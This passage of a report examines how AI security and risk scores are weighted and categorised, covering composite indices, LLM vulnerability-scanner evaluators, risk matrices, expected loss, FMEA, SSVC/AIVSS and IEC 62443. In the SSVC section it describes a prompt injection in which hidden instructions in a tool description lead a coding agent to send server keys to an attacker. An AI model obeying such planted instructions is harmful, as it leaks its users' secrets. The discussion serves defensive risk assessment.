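People who read that four dimensions count for 25% each tend to assume that each has a quarter of the influence on the result. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli showed in *Ratings and Rankings: Voodoo or Science?* (2013) why this is often wrong. They measure a component's influence by how much of the variation in the final scores would disappear, on average, if that component were fixed:

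$$S_i = \frac{\operatorname{Var}\big(E[y \mid x_i]\big)}{\operatorname{Var}(y)}$$

If the total $y$ is a weighted sum of independent components $x_i$, each component's share of the variance in $y$ is $w_i^2\sigma_i^2$ divided by the sum of the same quantity over all components, where $w_i$ is the component's weight and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. For example, suppose two components each have a weight of one half, and their scores have standard deviations of 20 and 5. The first component then accounts for 400/425, or 94%, of the variance in the total.

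The framework rating has a milder version of the same imbalance. Governance and risk analysis each have a weight of 25%, but governance does more to separate the twelve companies because its scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, compared with 7 for risk analysis. The most extreme case is the criterion for expressing risk tolerance as a product of severity and probability, which carries 2.3% of the total weight. Every company scored zero on it, so it lowers all the totals but would not affect their order even if its weight were doubled.

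A component with a small weight can track the total score closely if it rises and falls with components that have large weights. The measure of influence from Paruolo and colleagues counts this shared variation for each component, so the influences of correlated components can add up to more than 100%.

### CAPE: testing weights on thirty projects

*CAPE* (Podder, Koscinski and Ray, 2026) includes one of the more thorough weight tests in this field. CAPE ranks the known flaws that a scanner finds in a program's third-party packages, so that developers can see which to fix first. It combines four components, each from 0 to 1. Severity is the CVSS base score divided by ten. Reachability records whether any path through the program leads to the flawed package. Code evidence records whether the installed copy contains the flawed lines. Centrality measures how much of the program depends on the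 package.

The weights come from the Analytic Hierarchy Process, which converts experts' pairwise comparisons of the components into percentages. Podder and colleagues halved each weight in turn, then raised it by half. They compared the new rankings with the original ones in 30 open-source projects containing 6,138 flaws, using a version of Kendall's tau that corrects for ties.

| Component | Weight | Halved: median tau (lowest) | Raised by half: median tau (lowest) | Projects below 0.90 (halved, raised) |
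|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.318 | 0.938 (0.829) | 0.954 (0.839) | 8, 6 |
| Reachability | 0.261 | 0.965 (0.926) | 0.986 (0.852) | 0, 1 |
| Code evidence | 0.227 | 0.975 (0.852) | 0.980 (0.928) | 1, 0 |
| Centrality | 0.193 | 0.942 (0.760) | 0.976 (0.901) | 10, 0 |

Ignoring ties, a tau of 0.94 means that about 3% of all pairs of flaws changed order, and a tau of 0.76 means that 12% did. Changing the smallest weight disturbed the order most. In a third of the projects, halving the weight of centrality lowered tau below 0.90, Podder and colleagues' threshold for stability.

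A median above 0.93 shows that a typical project's ranking would be similar under somewhat different weights. This is useful, but it doesn't support their conclusion that the stable medians validate the weights, because a stable ranking can still be wrong. A developer's own project may also be among the ten that moved most.

CAPE also shows how a rule outside the weighted sum can make one of the sum's components nearly redundant. Removing reachability from the sum hardly changed ranking quality, despite its weight of 0.261, because a separate rule multiplies the score by 0.4 if CAPE has looked for the flawed code and no path leads to the package. Another rule then raises the score to at least 0.80 if the flawed lines are present. One flaw in the fast-xml-parser package has a weighted sum of 0.569, which the first rule cuts to 0.228 and the second raises to 0.800. Any flaw whose code is present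 but unreachable scores exactly 0.800, whatever the four weights are, because the first rule leaves a score of at most 0.4.

The researchers then tried 969 weight sets on one project, the agent framework OpenClaw. They judged each set by how well its ten highest-ranked flaws matched those that should rank first. Many sets scored perfectly, and the best ones put most of the weight on code evidence. But the researchers had no independent labels for the flaws. They derived the correct answers from reachability and code evidence, two of the four components they were weighting, so code evidence was likely to do well. They acknowledge a risk of partial self-evaluation, and they kept the original weights rather than tune them to one project.

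### Components that count the same event

CAPE's components at least describe different things. *ToolPrivacyBench* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines five measures that overlap by design. The benchmark tests whether an agent passes private information only to the tools that need it. For example, a payment tool may need the last digits of a card but not a patient's symptoms. Each case specifies which private facts each tool may receive, and the benchmark checks the records of what the agent sent.

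The first measure is the share of possible forbidden disclosures that the agent made. The second weights each disclosure by how sensitive the information is, and the third averages the rates of the separate tools. The fourth counts only disclosures in free-text fields such as notes and messages, and the fifth counts only those in the middle steps of the task. The combined index gives each measure a weight of 0.2 and runs from 0 to 100, where lower is better.

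A single mistake can therefore raise three, four or all five of the measures. In a hypothetical example, an agent calls five tools once each, three of them in the middle of the task. Each tool has four equally sensitive private facts that it must not receive. If the agent puts one forbidden fact into a note during a middle step, all five measures rise, and the index is 5.7. If it puts one into a structured field in the last step, only the first three rise, and the index is 3.0. With equal weights, the first leak scores almost twice as high as the second, although the same kind of fact reached one wrong tool in both cases. That difference may be defensible, since notes get passed around, but it isn't obvious from five weights of 0.2.

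The overlap also limits what a weight test can establish, because measures that count many of the same leaks tend to rise and fall together. Different weights will therefore often produce similar rankings, and a high rank correlation would partly reflect the shared leaks rather than independent evidence that one agent is safer. Every free-text disclosure counted in the fourth measure also counts in the first, with the same denominator, so moving weight from the first to the fourth can never raise an agent's index. An author could use this shift to make all the results look better without changing any data.

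Hu and colleagues recommend reading the index only together with its components, and their results support this. On the cases they wrote themselves, the nine agents have index values between 19 and 28, which suggests a fairly uniform problem. The separate rates are more useful to a developer. The agents made 51% of the possible forbidden disclosures to ticketing tools and 35% of those in handoffs to another team.

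### Errors that no reweighting can find

All these tests take the component scores as given. If the scores are wrong, changing the weights only produces different averages of wrong numbers.

Vulnerability scanners for language models measure attack success rates by sending hostile prompts and having an evaluator decide from each reply whether the attack worked. The evaluator may be a simple rule, such as a search for refusal phrases, or another language model. In *When Scanners Lie*, Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026) kept the attacks and replies fixed and changed only the evaluator. They ran the open-source scanner Garak on three models and collected about 23,000 prompts with replies in 25 attack categories. They then compared the judgements of Garak's own evaluators, which are mostly rules, with those of the model Grok-4.1.

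Garak's evaluators and Grok-4.1 disagreed on more than 5% of the replies in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. They disagreed on 97% of replies in the Misleading category but only 1.3% in Continuation. To find out which was right, Erez and colleagues used GPT-5.2 as a reference. Across the 22 disputed categories, Grok-4.1 matched it 89% of the time and Garak's evaluators 72%, though Garak's evaluators did better in four categories. A majority vote among three language models reached 88%, slightly below the best single judge.

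The accuracy figures depend on GPT-5.2 being right. One of the researchers labelled 200 replies by hand and agreed with it on 93%, which is decent support but comes from one person on the project. The disagreement rates don't depend on GPT-5.2, and they are enough to show that the choice of evaluator matters. If a security report averages the success rates of the 25 categories, its author could test ten thousand sets of weights and find a stable result, then get a different one by changing the evaluator. If the evaluator misses successful attacks in every category, every possible weighted average will be too low.

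The values a scheme assigns to facts can cause the same trouble. CAPE gives code evidence a value of 0.8 out of 1 if the affected files are installed but already contain the fix, and 0.5 if the files are missing. A patched flaw in OpenClaw scores 0.817 partly because of that 0.8, and would score 0.635 if a patch counted as zero. Halving and raising the weights does not test the choice of 0.8.

RISK-MAP's Monte Carlo analysis could not have revealed the data collection that its list of attacks left out, because a missing threat has a weight of zero in every run. The framework rating also leaves out what companies actually do. Stelling and colleagues note that xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released a model without the usual safety documentation. They also point out that a company can score well for having a threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch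 anything.

The choice of evidence can affect a rating more than the choice of weights. Stelling and colleagues give Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, whereas AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also considers research and other practices, gives Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. No weighting of the four dimensions that Stelling and colleagues use could reproduce that 15-point gap. Google DeepMind's largest possible lead is seven points, which comes from counting only risk treatment.

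Changing the weights can't show whether defences depend on each other. To test for this, an assessor has to change the model of how the components combine, for example by assuming that two defences fail together, and then recompute the score.

### What to publish with a weighted score

A report should give the component scores first, with the exact weights and any rules that override them, so that readers can apply their own weights and find mistakes. In the revised framework rating, Naver scores 10%, 0% and 0% on the three criteria about risk indicators, but the subtotal is 15%, which is higher than any average of those scores could be. The error changes Naver's total by only about half a point, and people outside the team could not have noticed it without the criterion scores.

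For each weight, the report should give the range over which the main conclusion holds. "Anthropic ranks above OpenAI if governance counts for at least 19%, with the rest shared equally" is more useful than a rank correlation (tau) of 0.91, because a reader can decide whether 19% is a sensible minimum. The report should name any pair that changes places under a plausible weighting, especially if the change affects first place or the last finding that a team has time to fix. If it summarizes rank correlations across many projects, it should give the worst result as well as the median.

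Many assessments cover only one product, so there is no ranking to change, and the weights matter only if they move the score into a different band. Assessors can check this by hand, because moving a share $\delta$ of the weight from a component with score $x_i$ to one with score $x_j$ changes the total by $\delta(x_j - x_i)$. Suppose a product scores 6.8 for risk, the High band starts at 7.0, and two of its components score 4 and 9. Moving four percentage points of weight from the first to the second adds 0.2 and makes the product High. A buyer should know this before signing a contract that depends on the product being Medium. Schemes that assign a category directly, such as decision trees, have no weights to vary, but assessors can change one answer at a time and record which changes alter the category.

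The report also needs to identify who or what produced each input, including the version of any automated evaluator. If two evaluators often disagree, the analyst should calculate the total with each and publish both results. For attack success rates, comparing these totals will often reveal more than testing another thousand sets of random weights.

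## Risk matrices, Action Priority and SSVC: tables that assign a category

A designer who distrusts weights can use a lookup table instead of a formula. Safety engineers have long used such tables to sort hazards by likelihood and harm. The car industry switched to one in 2019, and some security teams use one to decide how fast to fix a flaw. Nobody adds or multiplies the ratings, so Stevens's objection to arithmetic on ordinal scales doesn't apply. But a table can still put two risks in the wrong order, and its designer has to decide how much each rating matters.

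### Risk matrices and Cox's results

A risk matrix has likelihood along one side and harm along the other, with a category such as Low, Medium or High in each cell. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* describes it as a screening tool for deciding which risks to treat first and which can wait. Risk matrices are common in many industries. JPT's *Risk management*, an article in an oil industry journal, reports that a search for the term in one technical database returned 527 papers.

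*What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) makes the best-known criticism, which is that a matrix can give the quantitatively smaller risk the higher category. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses the matrix from a US military standard. One leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the highest frequency rating. The harm from an ounce is rated negligible, so the first leak is Medium, while the harm from ten pounds is rated at least marginal, so the second is High. Yet the first leak loses 840 ounces (52.5 pounds) a week, more than five times as much as the second.

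In that example, the top frequency category is so wide that it hides most of the difference between the leaks. Choosing the boundaries more carefully reduces this problem but can't remove it. The matrix below plots likelihood from 0 to 1 against harm as a share of the largest possible loss, with boundaries at one third and two thirds.

| Likelihood | Harm below 1/3 | Harm from 1/3 to 2/3 | Harm above 2/3 |
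|---|---|---|---|
| Above 2/3 | Low | Medium | High |
| From 1/3 to 2/3 | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Below 1/3 | Low | Low | Low |

In a three-by-three matrix with three categories, only this pattern meets three conditions that Cox proposed, according to Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proof. The first condition is that every High risk must be larger than every Low one. The second is that a risk whose likelihood and harm both increase must pass through another category between Low and High. The third is that the highest and lowest categories must be consistent, so that a cell with the same range of risks as the High cells, and no overlap with the Low ones, is also High.

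Suppose the largest possible loss is €1 million. The matrix rates a 35% chance of losing €350,000 as Medium and a 90% chance of losing €300,000 as Low. The expected losses are €122,500 and €270,000, so the smaller risk gets the higher category, even though the matrix's pattern meets Cox's conditions.

This happens because the cells have horizontal and vertical edges, while curves of equal risk slope downwards. If $x$ is harm and $y$ is likelihood, all risks of size $n$ lie on the curve $xy = n$, which crosses cells of different categories. In this matrix, an average loss between about €111,000 and €333,000 can be either Low or Medium. Mistakes arise when comparing a risk that is moderate in both harm and likelihood with one that is high in one but just below a boundary in the other.

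Cox also found that if someone picks two hazards at random, a typical matrix will seldom show clearly and correctly which is larger, perhaps less than one time in ten. Many pairs fall into the same category, and others fall into overlapping categories.

Risk matrices perform worst when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe. Take a two-by-two matrix with both boundaries at 0.5. A risk is Low if both values are below the boundary, Medium if one is above it and High if both are. Suppose likelihood and harm always add up to 0.75. A risk with a likelihood of 0.35 and a harm of 0.40 is Low, with a size of 0.14. One with a likelihood of 0.10 and a harm of 0.65 is Medium, with a size of only 0.065. With this sum, every Medium risk is smaller than every Low one, so a manager who treats the Medium risks first would do better choosing at random. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless"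 in such cases. AI security findings may often follow this pattern, as the chatbot and the payment agent did.

These objections apply to requirement levels as much as to scores. If a Medium rating requires controls and a Low rating doesn't, the owner of the €122,500 risk has to pay for controls that the owner of the €270,000 risk can skip. The table avoids arithmetic, but multiplying the two quantities would have ordered the risks correctly.

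A designer may have good reasons to depart from that order, such as wanting to treat one disaster as worse than many small losses with the same total. But no such reason explains this example, because the two possible losses are nearly the same size.

Cox's other two objections are about how people use matrices. First, assessors can't classify severity objectively when the harm is uncertain. Suppose a data leak usually costs €1,000 but in one case out of a hundred costs €10 million. One assessor might rate the usual cost, another the worst case and a third the average, and all three would be following the instructions. Second, the categories are a poor basis for dividing a budget because they don't reflect how much harm a countermeasure would prevent. Spending €50,000 to eliminate a Medium risk may prevent more harm than spending the same amount to reduce a High risk by 2%.

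### Expected loss

The yardstick in these examples is itself a single number. Expected loss is the probability of an event multiplied by the average harm if it happens, and the total for several events is the sum:

$$E = p_1L_1 + p_2L_2 + \dots + p_nL_n$$

An expected loss is an aggregate score without the faults of a sum of ratings. Probabilities and losses both have a true zero, and a euro lost to fraud equals a euro lost to downtime, so nobody has to choose weights. Expected losses can be added even if the events tend to happen together, provided that each $L$ leaves out harm already counted elsewhere. The two risks of €122,500 and €270,000 have a combined expected loss of €392,500, which a company can compare directly with the price of a control.

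The formula does need a common unit. The UK Ministry of Defence allows one matrix to cover harm to people, the environment, finances and reputation if assessors can express all the losses in common terms such as money. Expected loss has the same requirement. A company can count deaths and financial losses separately, but it has to assign a monetary value to a life to combine them.

Analysts also make mistakes when they estimate probability and harm separately. In an invented example, a payment agent's access controls have an even chance of working. If they work, an attack has a 1% chance of success, and a successful attack would cost €10,000. If they don't, the chance is 50% and the cost is €1 million. The expected loss is half of €100 plus half of €500,000, or about €250,000. An analyst who averages the probabilities (25.5%) and the costs (€505,000) and then multiplies them gets about €129,000,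 roughly half the right answer. The result is too low because failed controls make an attack both more likely to succeed and more expensive.

Even a correct expected loss leaves out how the losses are spread. A 1% chance of losing €10 million has the same expected loss as a certain loss of €100,000, but only the first could bankrupt a small firm. Krisper therefore recommends estimating ranges instead of single values, simulating many possible outcomes, and plotting the chance that the loss will exceed each amount. A company can then compare this curve with the losses it is willing to risk.

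The main obstacle to using expected loss is estimating the probabilities. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car theft from millions of past cases, but no such record exists for attacks on a new kind of AI agent. Multiplying a guess by a loss in euros can make the result look better supported than it is. Expected loss is a sound way to combine findings if evidence supports the estimates, or if the conclusion would survive a tenfold error in them.

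### Probabilistic risk assessment for AI

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace estimate the risk of rare disasters by tracing the chains of events that could cause them, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to general-purpose AI systems and expresses the estimates in wide bands.

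The assessors work through a list of the system's aspects, including its capabilities, specialist knowledge, access to tools and data, and the parts of society it could harm. For each aspect, they write scenarios that lead step by step from the system to a harm. They estimate the chance of each step, given the steps before it, and multiply these chances together. Suppose there is an 80% chance that a model has a dangerous capability, a 30% chance that someone then gets past its safeguards, and a 5% chance that this leads to an attack that kills 50 people. The scenario's probability is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.05, or 1.2%.

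The probability falls into one of nine likelihood levels, most of which cover a factor of ten. The harm falls into one of six severity levels, and a table assigns each combination a risk level from 0 to 9. The invented scenario has a probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 and harm in the second severity level, so its risk level is 5. If the last step had a 4% chance instead of 5%, the probability would be 0.96% and the risk level would be 4.

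Wisakanto and colleagues argue that a single figure for a whole system loses critical information about how different risks affect society. Their report card gives the highest risk level for each group of aspects, with separate columns for risks from a single aspect and risks from an interaction between aspects. It also maps the scenarios to six kinds of damage to society, such as critical infrastructure failure. A second table counts how many scenarios fall into each combination of likelihood and severity, and a log records the reasoning behind every estimate.

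The report card does include one overall figure, the highest risk level found in the assessment (the highest-value rule). Adding scenarios can raise this figure but never lower it, so a careful team may give a system a worse rating than a careless team would. The figure is also the same whether one scenario reaches level 7 or twenty do. The table of counts shows that difference, although the counts depend on how finely the assessors divide the scenarios.

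The risk level table can rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one, as any risk matrix can. It puts a 90% chance of 600 deaths (540 expected deaths) at level 5 and a 1 in 50 million chance of 600 million deaths (12 expected deaths) at level 6. Level 6 also covers expected losses from about 5 deaths to about 500,000. Wisakanto and colleagues could defend this ranking, since they argue that for global catastrophes the size of the harm matters more to decisions than a precise probability. Many people would agree, but then the table reflects a policy about catastrophes as well as an estimate of risk.

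The severity levels also contain a judgement about the price of a life. Each level has a minimum number of deaths and an equivalent amount of damage, and the last column of this table shows the damage divided by the deaths.

| Severity level | Deaths | Damage | Damage per death (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, marginal | 1 | $10 million | $10 million |
| 2, tragic | 20 | $200 million | $10 million |
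| 3, severe | 700 | $7 billion | $10 million |
| 4, devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | $1 million |
| 5, extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | $10 million |
| 6, globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | $0.8 million |

The price is $10 million at four of the six levels. At level 6, that price would give $5,000 trillion, more than all the wealth in the world, so a lower figure makes sense. The level 4 figure looks like a misprint for $400 billion. If it is, the table rates purely financial losses between $40 billion and $400 billion one severity level too high, and a likely loss of $100 billion gets a risk level of 8 instead of 7. The likelihood scale also has a gap. Level 1 ends at 1 in 100 million and level 0 starts at 1 in a trillion, so a scenario with a probability of 1 in a billion has no level.

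Such slips are easy to fix, and readers can find them because the tables are public. It is harder to tell whether the estimates are reliable. Wisakanto and colleagues concede that the results may not be perfectly reproducible and that nobody can easily check predictions about events that have never happened. When they published the method, its spreadsheet was an early version in initial user testing, and they were still planning to publish case studies.

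### The car industry's switch to Action Priority

Car engineers use failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to find faults before a car reaches its buyer. A team lists the ways each part or production step could fail. It rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for occurrence (how often the cause arises) and for detection, where 10 means the maker's tests are unlikely to catch it. For decades, teams multiplied the three ratings to get a risk priority number from 1 to 1,000.

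Krisper objects that multiplication isn't defined for ordinal ratings. He also points out that the severity scale puts four different things in one sequence: annoyances, then failures of secondary functions, primary functions, and safety. He questions whether a hazard is less severe just because someone can detect it. It isn't, but a fault that a factory test catches won't hurt a driver, so there is a case for counting detection somewhere. Multiplying the ratings, however, lets good detection offset any amount of severity.

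Many combinations of ratings also tie, because the thousand possible combinations give only 120 different products. For example, 24 combinations have a product of exactly 120. Three of those 24 could describe these invented failures.

| Failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Product | Action Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake hose leaks | 10 | 4 | 3 | 120 | High |
| Engine won't start | 8 | 3 | 5 | 120 | Medium |
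| Dashboard trim rattles | 3 | 5 | 8 | 120 | Low |

The last column comes from the method that replaced multiplying the three ratings. The industry bodies AIAG (United States) and VDA (Germany) published it in a joint FMEA handbook in 2019. The method groups each rating into a few ranges and uses a table to assign every combination of ranges an Action Priority of High, Medium or Low. The table puts most emphasis on severity, then occurrence, then detection.

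For a High Action Priority, the team has to improve the controls that prevent or detect the failure, or document why the existing ones are adequate. For Medium it should do one or the other, and for Low it could. This makes Action Priority a weak kind of requirement level, because it can require a response but doesn't specify how much protection is enough.

The table can rank two failures in the opposite order from the product of their ratings. A failure that could kill someone, rated 10 for severity, 4 for occurrence and 2 for detection, has a product of 80, but its priority is High. Another failure, rated 6, 5 and 6, has a product of 180, but its priority is Low. A team that acted only on products above 100 would have fixed the second failure and left the first.

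The new table removes the worst ties, but it has a fault that Cox's conditions would have ruled out. With severity at 10 and detection at 4, raising the occurrence rating from 3 to 4 moves the priority from Low to High, skipping Medium. Two engineers who disagree by one point about occurrence can therefore disagree about whether the team has to do anything. Like other levels, the three priorities can't rank a long list, so a team with two hundred High failures may be tempted to go back to multiplying the ratings.

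Car engineers use another table for functional safety, under the standard ISO 26262. They rate a hazardous situation for severity, exposure (how often or how long drivers are in that situation) and controllability (whether the driver can avert the harm). The table then assigns an automotive safety integrity level, which is a full requirement level, with stricter development requirements at each level up to D. Krisper explains that the table amounts to adding the three ranks. This can be reasonable if the scales are logarithmic, as he describes them. If every step on every scale multiplied the quantity by the same factor, adding the ranks would be equivalent to multiplying the quantities.

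On the exposure scale, one rank means a few times a year for most drivers, and the next means once a month or more for an average driver. Krisper asks where a situation that occurs six times a year belongs. Engineers can also choose whether to rate a situation by how often it arises or by how much of the driving time it takes up, and the two can give different ranks. According to Krisper, lowering a borderline rating can move the result from D to C and halve the development effort, which gives a company a strong reason to prefer the lower rating.

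### SSVC and a weakness in a coding agent

Spring and colleagues proposed Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC), a decision tree, to replace CVSS. *What is SSVC?*, from CERT/CC, the Carnegie Mellon centre that maintains the method, explains that SSVC rates the risk to a particular stakeholder rather than the technical severity. For example, the maker of a flawed component may want to patch it at once, while a company whose product contains the component but isn't exposed to the flaw can reasonably wait.

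Different organisations can therefore use different trees, and CISA has a customised one for the US government. CERT/CC's *Modeling Other Decisions and Customization Guidance* encourages organisations to adapt the decision process to their needs, but advises them not to change the existing questions, definitions or answers. Two organisations that define "active exploitation" in the same way can share that answer even if they act on it differently.

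The version for AI agents, CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, is a draft companion to OWASP's scoring system of the same name. Its tree has three questions with three answers each. The first is whether attackers are exploiting the weakness ("none", "public proof of concept" or "active"). The second is how powerful the agent is. A "copilot" works under human oversight and can't execute code, a "specialist" has a lot of autonomy within one domain, and a "prime mover" has broad autonomy and can direct other systems. The third is how much damage a compromise would do to the organisation or the public ("contained", "significant" or "critical"). The tree uses the same four actions as the original SSVC: Defer (no action for now), Scheduled (act during regular maintenance), Out-of-Cycle (act sooner than that) and Immediate (act at once).

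In one attack that OWASP describes, an attacker hides instructions in the description of a software tool. People can't see the instructions, but the agent reads them and sends the attacker secret files, such as server access keys, through an ordinary-looking tool call. Suppose a company's coding agent has this weakness. The agent writes and tests code under a developer's supervision, uses a few approved outside services, and keeps partial logs.

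The company first has to decide how powerful the agent is. CERT/CC's *AIVSS Agentic Impact Level* has a second table for this, also with three inputs. The agent's execution power is "capable", because it acts with supervision. Its environment is "connected", because outside signals influence it within limits. Its predictability is "uncertain", because the logs are incomplete. The table classifies an agent with these ratings as a "specialist". CERT/CC recommends rating the system as a whole and repeating the rating only occasionally, such as after a major update. This takes much less work than OWASP's score, which needs ten ratings of the agent for every finding.

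The company then rates the weakness itself. The method of attack is well known, which counts as a public proof of concept even if nobody has reported a real attack. An attacker with stolen server keys could disrupt a major internal system, so the company rates the damage as significant. The main table assigns Out-of-Cycle to the combination of "public proof of concept", "specialist" and "significant", which means the company should fix the weakness before the next regular maintenance.

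The table also shows what would change the action. If attackers start using the method against real targets, the action becomes Immediate. It becomes Scheduled if the company contains the damage by replacing the keys with ones that open only a test server, or if it restricts the agent enough to make it a copilot. A manager can see all of this without knowing any formula, which is SSVC's main advantage over a score such as 7.1.

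### Whether the answers are reliable

A decision tree needs consistent answers as much as a formula does. Analysts could easily disagree about how to apply some of the draft's definitions. "Significant" damage includes moderate financial loss and "critical" damage includes severe financial loss, but the draft gives no amounts for either. Mansour Bahar and Wazan's poor results with SSVC on known software flaws came from language models, so they are little evidence of how well two trained analysts would agree. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon calls SSVC "testable" and lists further testing of its decision trees as future work.

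The main table in the draft has only 27 rows, so anyone can test how much each answer matters. For each question, there are 18 ways to change the answer by one step while keeping the other two answers the same. The counts below come from CERT/CC's table.

| Question | Changes that alter the action, out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Exploitation | 11 |
| Damage | 10 |
| Power of the agent | 8 |

Moving from a public proof of concept to active exploitation changes the action in eight of nine cases, while moving from no exploitation to a proof of concept changes it in only three. Whether attackers are using the weakness therefore matters most. That is reassuring, because it is also the most factual distinction, and two analysts with the same incident reports should usually agree on it. The choice between significant and critical damage changes the action in six of nine cases but depends on much vaguer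 words.

These counts treat all rows as equally common. If most of a company's weaknesses are in copilots and have no known exploit, the first few rows matter far more to it than the rest. A better test would take the company's own findings from the past year, change one answer at a time, and count how many findings would have had a different deadline.

### The weights inside a table

CERT/CC did not have to assign weights to exploitation or damage to fill in the 27 rows. The rows still imply weights, and a simple points system reproduces the rows exactly.

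| Question | Lowest answer | Middle answer | Highest answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploitation | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Power of the agent | 0 | 2 | 5 |
| Damage | 0 | 2 | 6 |

The sum of the three numbers determines the action: 0 means Defer, 2 to 5 means Scheduled, 6 to 10 means Out-of-Cycle, and 11 or more means Immediate. The coding agent scores 2 + 2 + 2 = 6, which means Out-of-Cycle. As far as its documentation shows, CERT/CC didn't build the table this way, and other point values would also work. But a decision tree that can be rewritten as a weighted sum with cut-offs allows compensation, as any weighted sum does. In a copilot, for example, a weakness that could do critical damage but has no known exploit gets the same action as one that attackers are using to do contained damage.

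The table is easier to argue about than a points formula, because a critic can propose a different answer for one row without affecting the other 26, while changing a weight in a formula changes many results at once. A table can also express rules that no set of points could reproduce, such as an action that applies only to one unusual combination of inputs. However, a published weight is visible, while a reader of the table has to compare several rows to discover that active exploitation counts for much more than a proof of concept.

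Filling in a table row by row makes it easy to overlook how the rows fit together. In the draft's second table, an agent with "constrained" execution power is labelled a "prime mover" if its environment is "pervasive" and its behaviour is "opaque". The label contradicts the rating, because a prime mover is defined as having broad autonomy and a constrained agent as having limited ability to act on its own.

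The contradiction can affect the deadline. Suppose a weakness has no known exploit but could do critical damage. The action is Immediate if the weakness is in that constrained agent. It is only Out-of-Cycle if the weakness is in an agent with "high leverage" execution power, a connected environment and uncertain behaviour, because the table classes this agent as a specialist. The designers may have wanted to treat an untraceable agent as dangerous whatever its permissions. If so, they should change the definition of prime mover, because an analyst who rates the agent directly from the current definition would never call a constrained agent a prime mover.

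The draft was unfinished in January 2026. Its introduction was a placeholder, and its definition of each action only repeated the action's name; "Defer", for example, was defined as "Defer". A team that adopted the draft then would have had to set its own deadlines, decide who could grant exceptions, and check the rows against weaknesses the team had already dealt with.

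## IEC 62443: a required security level for each function

IEC 62443 is a series of standards for the control systems in factories, power plants and similar sites, developed jointly by the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the International Society of Automation. SSVC and risk matrices assign one category to each weakness or hazard, but under IEC 62443 an owner sets seven levels for each part of the plant, one per security function, and checks each level separately. According to *Cyber security of OT networks* (2025), the series has parts for plant owners, whole systems and component makers. It was not designed for AI, but its way of stating requirements works equally well for robots.

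### Four levels and seven functions

A security level describes the attacker that the protection must withstand. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (Braband, 2016) gives the definitions.

| Level | Attacker's means | Resources | Skills | Motivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None (a casual or accidental violation) | – | – | – |
| 2 | Simple | Few | General | Low |
| 3 | Sophisticated | Moderate | Specific to industrial control systems | Moderate |
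| 4 | Sophisticated | Extended | Specific to industrial control systems | High |

The owner chooses a level for each of seven functions, which the standard calls foundational requirements. They are, in the standard's order, identification and authentication (who or what is connecting), use control (what they may do), system integrity (freedom from tampering), data confidentiality, restricted data flow (which networks can exchange data), timely response to events, and resource availability.

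The seven levels form a vector, such as (4, 2, 3, 1, 2, 3, 2). There are $4^7$ = 16,384 possible vectors. One vector is at least as strict as another only if it is at least as high on all seven functions, so in many pairs neither vector is at least as strict as the other. Braband explains that requiring the same level for every function would often be wasteful. For example, confidentiality usually matters little in a safety system, and encrypting all its data could complicate testing and maintenance.

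Before setting levels, the owner divides the plant into zones, which are groups of equipment with the same security requirements. Each piece of equipment belongs to exactly one zone. The controlled connections between zones are called conduits. *Cybersecurity in Power Grids* (2026) explains that the strongest controls belong at the boundaries between zones, where they can stop an attack from spreading.

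Mobile machines are harder to fit into this scheme. *Towards an IT Security Risk Assessment Framework for Railway Automation* (Braband, 2017) points out that railways may need different procedures from factories, which usually have good physical protection and don't move. A robot that walks from a locked storeroom into a public corridor raises the same difficulty. One solution is to treat the robot as a zone of its own and its radio link as a conduit.

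Each zone has a target vector, which lists the security levels it needs according to the risk analysis. A product or system has a capability vector, which lists the highest levels it can reach when configured correctly. The achieved vector lists the levels of the finished installation under its actual conditions. If the achieved level is below the target on any function, the owner has to compensate with other measures, such as a locked room or a stricter procedure.

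### How a level selects duties

Part 3-3 of the standard lists requirements for each function and level. Even level 1 has 41. Braband found that railway safety standards already cover more than half of these, and that railway safety systems usually meet about another quarter as good practice. The rest mostly concern availability and traceability, which railway safety cases don't usually address.

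Higher security levels add to the basic requirements. For example, network segmentation, one of the requirements for restricted data flow, becomes stricter at each level, as *Market Research on IIoT Standard Compliance Monitoring Providers* (2023) describes.

| Level for restricted data flow | What network segmentation requires |
|---|---|
| 1 | Separate the control network from other networks logically, for example through software settings |
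| 2 | Separate them physically, with different hardware |
| 3 | Make the control network independent of the other networks |
| 4 | Isolate critical networks completely, with no conduits to them |

The catalogue lists what a system must be able to do. It does not cover setting target or achieved levels, according to iTeh's *EN IEC 62443-3-3:2019*, so a product that meets the requirements for level 3 may still be running at level 1 because nobody turned on the protection.

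*A Cross-Domain TARA-to-NAC Rule Mapping Methodology* (2026), which derives network access rules from threat analyses, notes that a target level doesn't by itself determine which rule to use. Engineers still have to decide which device may send which command through a conduit, and there is little guidance on conduits. An owner has to look elsewhere for requirements on the AI model itself, for example in Fraunhofer's catalog.

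### An invented robot in two workplaces

Suppose a manufacturer offers the same humanoid robot to a hospital, where it would fetch medicines and help patients stand, and to a warehouse, where it would move boxes. The levels below are invented, and for simplicity the robot achieves the same levels in both places.

| Function | Capability | Achieved | Hospital target | Warehouse target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
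| Identification and authentication | 3 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| Use control | 3 | 2 | **3** | 2 |
| System integrity | 3 | 2 | **3** | **3** |
| Data confidentiality | 2 | 1 | **3** | 1 |
| Restricted data flow | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Timely response to events | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
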